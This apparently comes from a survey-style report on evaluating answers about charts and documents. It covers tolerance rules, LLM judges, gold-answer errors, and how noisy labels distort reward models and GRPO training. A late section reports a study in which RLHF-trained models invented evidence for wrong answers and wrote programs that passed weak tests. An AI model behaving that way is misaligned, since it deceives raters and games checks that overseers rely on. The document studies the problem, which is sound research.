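*ChartQA* uses a different rule, known as relaxed accuracy. As *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) writes it, a numerical answer is correct if

|gold answer − model's answer| ÷ |gold answer| ≤ 0.05.

The table shows the results of applying both rules to the same answers, assuming that the software for the 5% rule can read numbers with and without commas.

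| Gold answer | Model's answer | Actually right? | ANLS | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412.5 | 41.25 | No | 0.60 | Rejects |
| −60.3% | 60.3% | No | 0.83 | Rejects |
| 1,358,000 | 1358000 | Yes | 0.78 | Accepts |
| 731 | 737 | No | 0.67 | Accepts |
| 2008 | 1995 | No | 0 | Accepts |

Leaving out a minus sign lowers an ANLS score less than leaving out two commas. The 5% rule handles both correctly but accepts a misread final digit. It is also too loose for years. *EvoChart* (2024) gives the example of 1995 and 2008, which differ by less than 1%. If the gold answer is 2008, the rule accepts every year from 1908 to 2108.

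The rule is nevertheless widespread, and *ChartAgent* (2025) lists about ten chart benchmarks and models whose evaluations use it. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder set of chart questions, requires an exact match for years but keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. *EvoChart* allows 5% only where a reader has to estimate the value, and the answer must match any value printed on the chart.

The 5% tolerance rule can also accept answers designed to be wrong. *ChartAttack* (2026) pairs correct answers about charts with the answers that a misleading version of the chart would produce. An audit of 17,300 pairs found 306 in which the misleading answer was within 5% of the correct one, so a model misled by the chart would still be marked correct.

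According to Tang and colleagues, the original scoring for the program versions of the financial datasets *FinQA* and *TAT-QA* allowed a 1% margin, and the scoring for *FinanceMath* ignored units and signs, so it would accept 60.3% for −60.3%. Tang and colleagues allow only 0.2%, so questions have to specify the number of decimals. Revenue growth in the invented table is 5.24% to two decimals. An answer of 5.2% is correctly rounded to one decimal, but it would fail because it is 0.8% below 5.24%.

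Some answers lose marks only because of their format. *InfoDet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model lost marks on *ChartQAPro* for adding "≈" or "about" to a number when the prompt had asked for a single word. *ChartAgent* avoids some such losses by having a language model put the model's answer and the gold answer into the same format before comparing them, for example by changing "seven" to 7. In samples of 100 answers per dataset, the conversion was accurate more than 97% of the time.

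### A model that compares the answer with the gold answer

Zhang replaced the string comparison in *MMLongBench-Doc* with a language model that judges whether a response means the same thing as the gold answer. The judge receives the question, the gold answer, the expected format and the full response, and returns either "equivalent" or "not equivalent". Differences in wording, separators and list order don't matter. A response is wrong if it gives a different value, omits or adds a list item, or lists many possibilities to be sure of including the right one.

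Zhang deliberately withheld the document from the judge, because a judge that reads documents can fail on scans or damaged text layers and then report that a correct answer was invented. But without the document, the judge repeats every error in the gold answers. With the original gold answer of 60.3% for Amazon, it would reject a response of −60.3%. People who grade responses against an answer sheet without opening the document have the same problem.

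Sourati and colleagues also use a judge that sees only the question, the gold answer and the response, and marks each response correct, partly correct or incorrect. To test it, they had a second model from another developer regrade 3,323 of the responses. The two judges gave the same grade 88.9% of the time and differed on about 370 responses, nearly always by one level. This agreement shows how consistently models apply the marking scheme, but not how reliable the gold answers are, because both judges were given the same ones.

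For 9.2% of the test questions (about 134), none of the nine models that Sourati and colleagues tested gave a full answer, even with the right pages. Questions about tables make up 37% of the test but 62% of these failures. Sourati and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of reading tables, with good evidence. When they gave GPT-5.4 human transcriptions of the tables along with the right pages, its accuracy on tables from financial reports rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. But if an annotator mistyped a figure in a transcription and then used it to write the gold answer, the transcription would lead a model to the same wrong answer. Such errors are unlikely to explain much of the 41-point rise, but rechecking the 134 questions against the PDFs would show whether they explain some of the failures.

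### Repairing a question

If the document gives one clear answer, correcting the gold answer fixes the error. An ambiguous question is harder to fix, because changing the gold answer only replaces one reading with another.

Zhang prefers to reword such questions to state the intended reading, but new wording can introduce new ambiguity. The first rewording of the total debt question asked for all debt plus all lease liabilities. This settled whether to include leases, but a note in the filing mentioned another $41 million of short-term borrowings, which "all debt" would also cover. The final version names the balance sheet lines to add. A question about "key financials" could name the required figures or the summary page that contains them.

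Rewording every ambiguous question also means the dataset can't test how a system handles ambiguity. People who ask about total debt rarely name the balance sheet lines, and a useful system would flag the ambiguity and list the lines it added.

Listing several gold answers leaves the original question unchanged and works well when one answer can be written in different forms, such as −60.3% and "a decrease of 60.3%". It works less well for different readings of the question, because the score doesn't show whether a model chose one reading or confused the two. A wrong addition is also hard to discover later. If somebody adds "none" as a gold answer to a question whose answer is one item, every model that answers "none" will be marked correct, and no score will look suspicious.

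The editors should publish the evidence for whichever repair they choose. For most of the 106 changes, Zhang gives the original annotation, the new one, and either a quotation from the page or the arithmetic. A reader who disagrees about total debt can see which lines Zhang added together and dispute that choice without finding the table again.

Publishing corrections doesn't show how many faults remain. To estimate that, the editors would need to check a random sample of questions, including ones that every model got right. By checking about 300 of the 1,082 questions in *MMLongBench-Doc*, they could estimate an error rate near 10% to within about three percentage points. Checkers should answer each question from the document before they see the gold answer.

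## What rating errors do to reward models and training

A mistake in checking an answer can affect a model's training in two ways. First, raters' preferences can train a reward model, whose scores then guide the model that answers questions. Second, software can reward a model for matching a gold answer, so if the gold answer is wrong, the software directly rewards a wrong answer. Both methods usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

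### A wrongly ordered pair

For each pair of answers, reward-model training lowers −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The size of this function's slope, 1 − σ(Δ), determines how strongly training on that pair pushes the two scores apart.

Suppose one answer says the invented company lost $412 thousand in the quarter, another says $412 million, and the reward model already scores the true answer 2 points higher. If a rater prefers the true answer, training widens the gap with a push of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If the rater overlooks the scale and prefers the false answer, training narrows the gap with a push of 1 − σ(−2) = 0.88, so one wrong label at this gap cancels about seven correct ones.

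If a share e of the labels for pairs like this is wrong, the pushes balance when the true answer leads by

ln((1 − e) ÷ e).

The correct answer scores 2.9 points higher than the false one when 5% of the labels are wrong, and 1.4 points higher when 20% are. The lead falls to zero at 50%, and beyond that the false answer scores higher.

Random rating errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, but systematic errors can reverse it for one type of claim. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels (6%) are wrong. If the errors are random, the reward model scores the better answer about 2.8 points higher across all types of pair. But if all 60 fall on the 100 pairs where one answer ignores a footnote, 60% of those labels are wrong, and a reward model that can recognise such pairs will score the answer that ignores the footnote 0.4 points higher.

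A rater who accepts any answer whose digits appear on the page can't tell $412 thousand from $412 million, so they will choose on something else, such as which answer reads better. If that is unrelated to which answer is correct, half of those labels will be wrong. The reward model then learns the rater's taste in writing and nothing about scale.

### What approvals and rejections are worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 10% are wrong. Raters catch 60% of the wrong claims and reject 10% of the true ones.

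| | True claims | Wrong claims | Share of verdicts that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (850) | 810 | 40 | 4.7% |
| Rejected (150) | 90 | 60 | 60% |

If a developer trains a model to imitate the approved claims, 4.7% of those claims will be wrong, about half the original rate. The rejections are much less reliable, and using them as examples of what to avoid would mostly discourage true statements. Rechecking the 150 rejections would find up to 90 mistakes, compared with at most 40 among the 850 approvals, but the mistaken approvals are the ones that teach the model to repeat false claims.

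If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, a true claim earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The model still earns more for true claims, but the difference is half what it would be with perfect raters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning becomes unreliable beyond some level of noise. In the simple calculation above, true claims stop earning more than wrong ones when raters approve both equally often.

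Raters can reach that point for one type of error while their average catch rate still looks good. Suppose a third of the wrong claims have the wrong scale, and raters catch only 10% of those but 85% of the others. The average is still 60%. A claim with the wrong scale now earns 0.9, the same as a true claim, so training does not discourage it. If training then removes all the other errors, the raters' catch rate falls from 60% to 10%, although they are working as before. A catch rate measured before training may therefore be much higher than the rate afterwards.

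### How raters label document items

*MM-RLHF*, the dataset of ranked answers, includes questions about charts and text in images. Its statistics group image questions by length and format, so they don't show how many concern documents. Eight experts periodically checked the annotators' work, and annotators redid poor-quality samples. The written guidelines on accuracy cover objects, their relationships, and attributes such as colour and size, which would help a rater notice a car that isn't in the photograph. They don't mention reading column headings.

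To break ties, annotators had to write a correct answer when every answer was poor, and add errors to one when all were equally good. For documents, adding errors this way could produce pairs that differ only in scale, sign or column, with no doubt about which answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the data. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points on *DocVQA*, 0.3 to 0.5 on *InfographicVQA* and 0.5 to 1.2 on *ChartQA*. The win rate on a conversation benchmark rose by 2 to 22 points. General preference labels seem to improve conversation more than document reading, but the results don't show whether rating errors contribute to this difference.

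Other teams reuse these labels. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a collection of about 200,000 pairs that combines *MM-RLHF* with other preference datasets, so one rater's mistake can affect several reward models.

Agreement between raters gives some idea of how often they make random errors. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, telling the three experts to concentrate on major errors raised the share of answers on which they all agreed about correctness from 61% to 75%. If the raters had made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 15% of the time before the change and 9% after it, and their majority vote would have been wrong about 6% of the time before and 2% after. This calculation leaves out systematic errors that all three share, which do the most harm to a reward model.

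Rating scales can build in a systematic error too. Raters for *OCR-Quality* (2025) saw a page image beside the text software had extracted from it, and chose one of four grades. The second-best grade, "good", is for small mistakes that don't affect understanding, such as errors in punctuation and spacing. A rater in a hurry could easily give the same grade to a page with a misplaced decimal point.

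### How well reward models judge

According to *You Only Judge Once* (2026), the main multimodal reward benchmarks cover perception, invented content, reasoning, safety, general questions about images, and video. Documents are not a separate category, so the overall scores are only an indirect guide to how well a reward model judges answers about documents.

On *Multimodal RewardBench*, the best models picked the better of two answers 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two categories closest to document work, the best scores were 69% for mathematics, which includes questions about charts, and 65% for coding, which includes reproducing screenshots of tables and equations. These models were from late 2024, and current ones should do better.

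A reward model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on *MM-RLHF* ordered 85% of 170 pairs from that dataset correctly. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that the same model scored 50% on VL-RewardBench, where two other reward models of the same size scored 66% and 73%.

Training the reward model on raters' reasons made it more accurate. A version trained only on preferences was right on 75% of the 170 pairs. Training it to write a critique first, based on the raters' own short reasons, raised this to 79%, and using longer versions of those reasons raised it to 85%. Accuracy reached 93% when the model was given the human reasons for the answers it was scoring, so much of its remaining difficulty was in finding the fault, which is also the hard part for raters. A reason such as "used the six-month column" gives the model help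 with finding the fault that a preference alone doesn't.

*ChartNet* (2026) provides some evidence from charts. Two people graded tables that a model had extracted from chart images, and their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Grades from GPT-4o, an older model used as an automatic judge, correlated well with a human grader's on the output of a good extraction model (0.86) and less well on that of a weak one (0.62). GPT-4o was also slightly too lenient on poor output. If a lenient judge were used as a reward, it would give credit to some of the tables that most need correcting.

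### Gold answers as rewards

On the second route, a common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and software turns each reward R into an advantage:

advantage = (R − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the gold answer for the invented company's quarterly operating result is 412, because the annotator missed the brackets that mark the figure as negative. In 16 attempts, the model answers −412 fifteen times and 412 once. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.9, while each right answer gets −0.26. If all 16 answers were −412, every reward would be zero and the question would have no effect. A wrong gold answer therefore harms training only if the model sometimes gives that answer, which is likely when annotators and models misread pages in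 the same ways.

Recent document systems use different rules to reward answers. *DocMIDE* (2026) sets its answer reward to 1 for an exact match with the gold answer and 0 otherwise. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule for charts and OCR, but uses a model as judge for long documents. For questions about text in images, *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) rewards answers using ANLS, which gives partial credit for nearly matching strings.

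Partial credit can cause training to reinforce an error. Suppose the gold answer is −60.3%, and of 16 answers, 4 are right, 4 leave out the minus sign and 8 are completely wrong. The table shows the results of the GRPO formula under both scoring rules.

| Answer | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| −60.3% | +1.73 | +1.17 |
| 60.3% | −0.58 | +0.81 |
| Completely wrong | −0.58 | −0.99 |

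Training with ANLS encourages the answer with the missing sign, though less strongly than the right answer, while training with exact matching discourages it. The harm from ANLS may be temporary, because once the completely wrong answers have disappeared, the answer with the missing sign becomes the worst in the group and its advantage turns negative. However, exact matching gives no reward for a correct answer in an unexpected format.

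Developers know about some of these problems. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) explains that a single text score gives "coarse and sometimes misleading signals" for tables and charts, and scores those separately. Its table score weights content and structure equally. Jiang and colleagues add up separate rewards for the cells a model cites, its calculation, its answer and its format, so a right answer from the wrong cells earns less than the full reward.

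*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to transcribe pages. One of the rewards checks whether the expected content is present but does not penalize wrong additions, which is close to passing any answer whose digits appear on the page. The system also penalizes chart transcriptions that include the numbers without tying them to their labels, and separately scores whether table contents are in the right cells. Both measures make it harder to earn rewards with digits alone.

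Even when the gold answer is correct, a reward based only on the final answer can give full marks to bad reasoning. Experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* examined solutions that had reached the right answer to mathematical questions, some of them about charts, and found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the solutions.

### Experiments with wrong gold answers

The clearest measurements of how rating errors affect training come from mathematics and database queries. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one dataset and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" gold answers were right. Earlier studies had suggested, partly from this dataset, that models could learn from almost entirely wrong gold answers.

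When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematical problems with only wrong gold answers, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct ones, and no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in the required format. When 10% of the gold answers were wrong, its accuracy was 1.5% lower. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so it could reproduce them easily, and it earned more than twice as much reward when trained on them as on correct answers. High rewards during training are therefore no evidence that the gold answers are right.

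Their second experiment used mistakes people had made. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with SQL queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the uncorrected set than on the corrected one. Writing a query is similar to choosing the cells and formula for a question about a table, but these models worked from databases and did not have to read a page.

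If the mathematical result carried over to documents, the error rate of about 7% that Tang and colleagues found in financial datasets would reduce accuracy by about 1%. The drop could be larger if the errors cluster in one type of question, such as those about losses.

Some researchers try to correct the reward instead of the data. Let a be the chance that a wrong answer passes the check and b the chance that a right one fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each reward R with

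(R − a) ÷ (1 − a − b).

For the raters who approve 40% of wrong claims and reject 10% of true ones, the correction sets the reward for an approval to 1.2 and for a rejection to −0.8. A true claim then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, and a wrong one receives 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, the same as with perfect raters. In mathematical tests with simulated random errors (a = 0.1 and b = 0.2), this correction and a related one brought results close to those of training without the errors.

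The correction works only if the error rates are the same for all claims. If raters approve 90% of claims with the wrong scale, such a claim still earns 1 after the correction, the same as a true one. Zhu and Kang tested the related correction on errors that varied from question to question. It gave no consistent improvement on the database questions, or even in the mathematical tests, where they supplied the true error rate.

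### Answers that convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. The tests used text and code, and the models are now old. In one task, which used long articles collected by Pang and colleagues, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, people had ten minutes to judge a program.

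The time limits applied only to these final judgements. For the articles, the training rewards came from reward models based on untimed human judgements or on general preferences between chatbots. Programs earned a reward of 1 for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

People approved more of the model's answers after training, but accuracy barely improved. The model got some questions about the articles wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests.

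Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models had never seen the articles. The model in training had seen only the beginning of each article, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

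They repeated the training for the general reward model with the full articles and a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the articles again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not all of the difference from the original result. They tested only this set-up and did not repeat the human judgements or the programming experiment. They still consider the underlying risk plausible.

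A reward model can receive a whole scanned page and still lack the evidence to check an answer. *DocReward* (2025) trains a model to score the layout and style of documents and limits its image input to 300,000 pixels. At that limit, digits in 8-point type on a letter-size page are less than five pixels tall. This resolution is enough to judge layout, but a reward model that had to check numbers in the same image could often only reward the answer that sounded more convincing.
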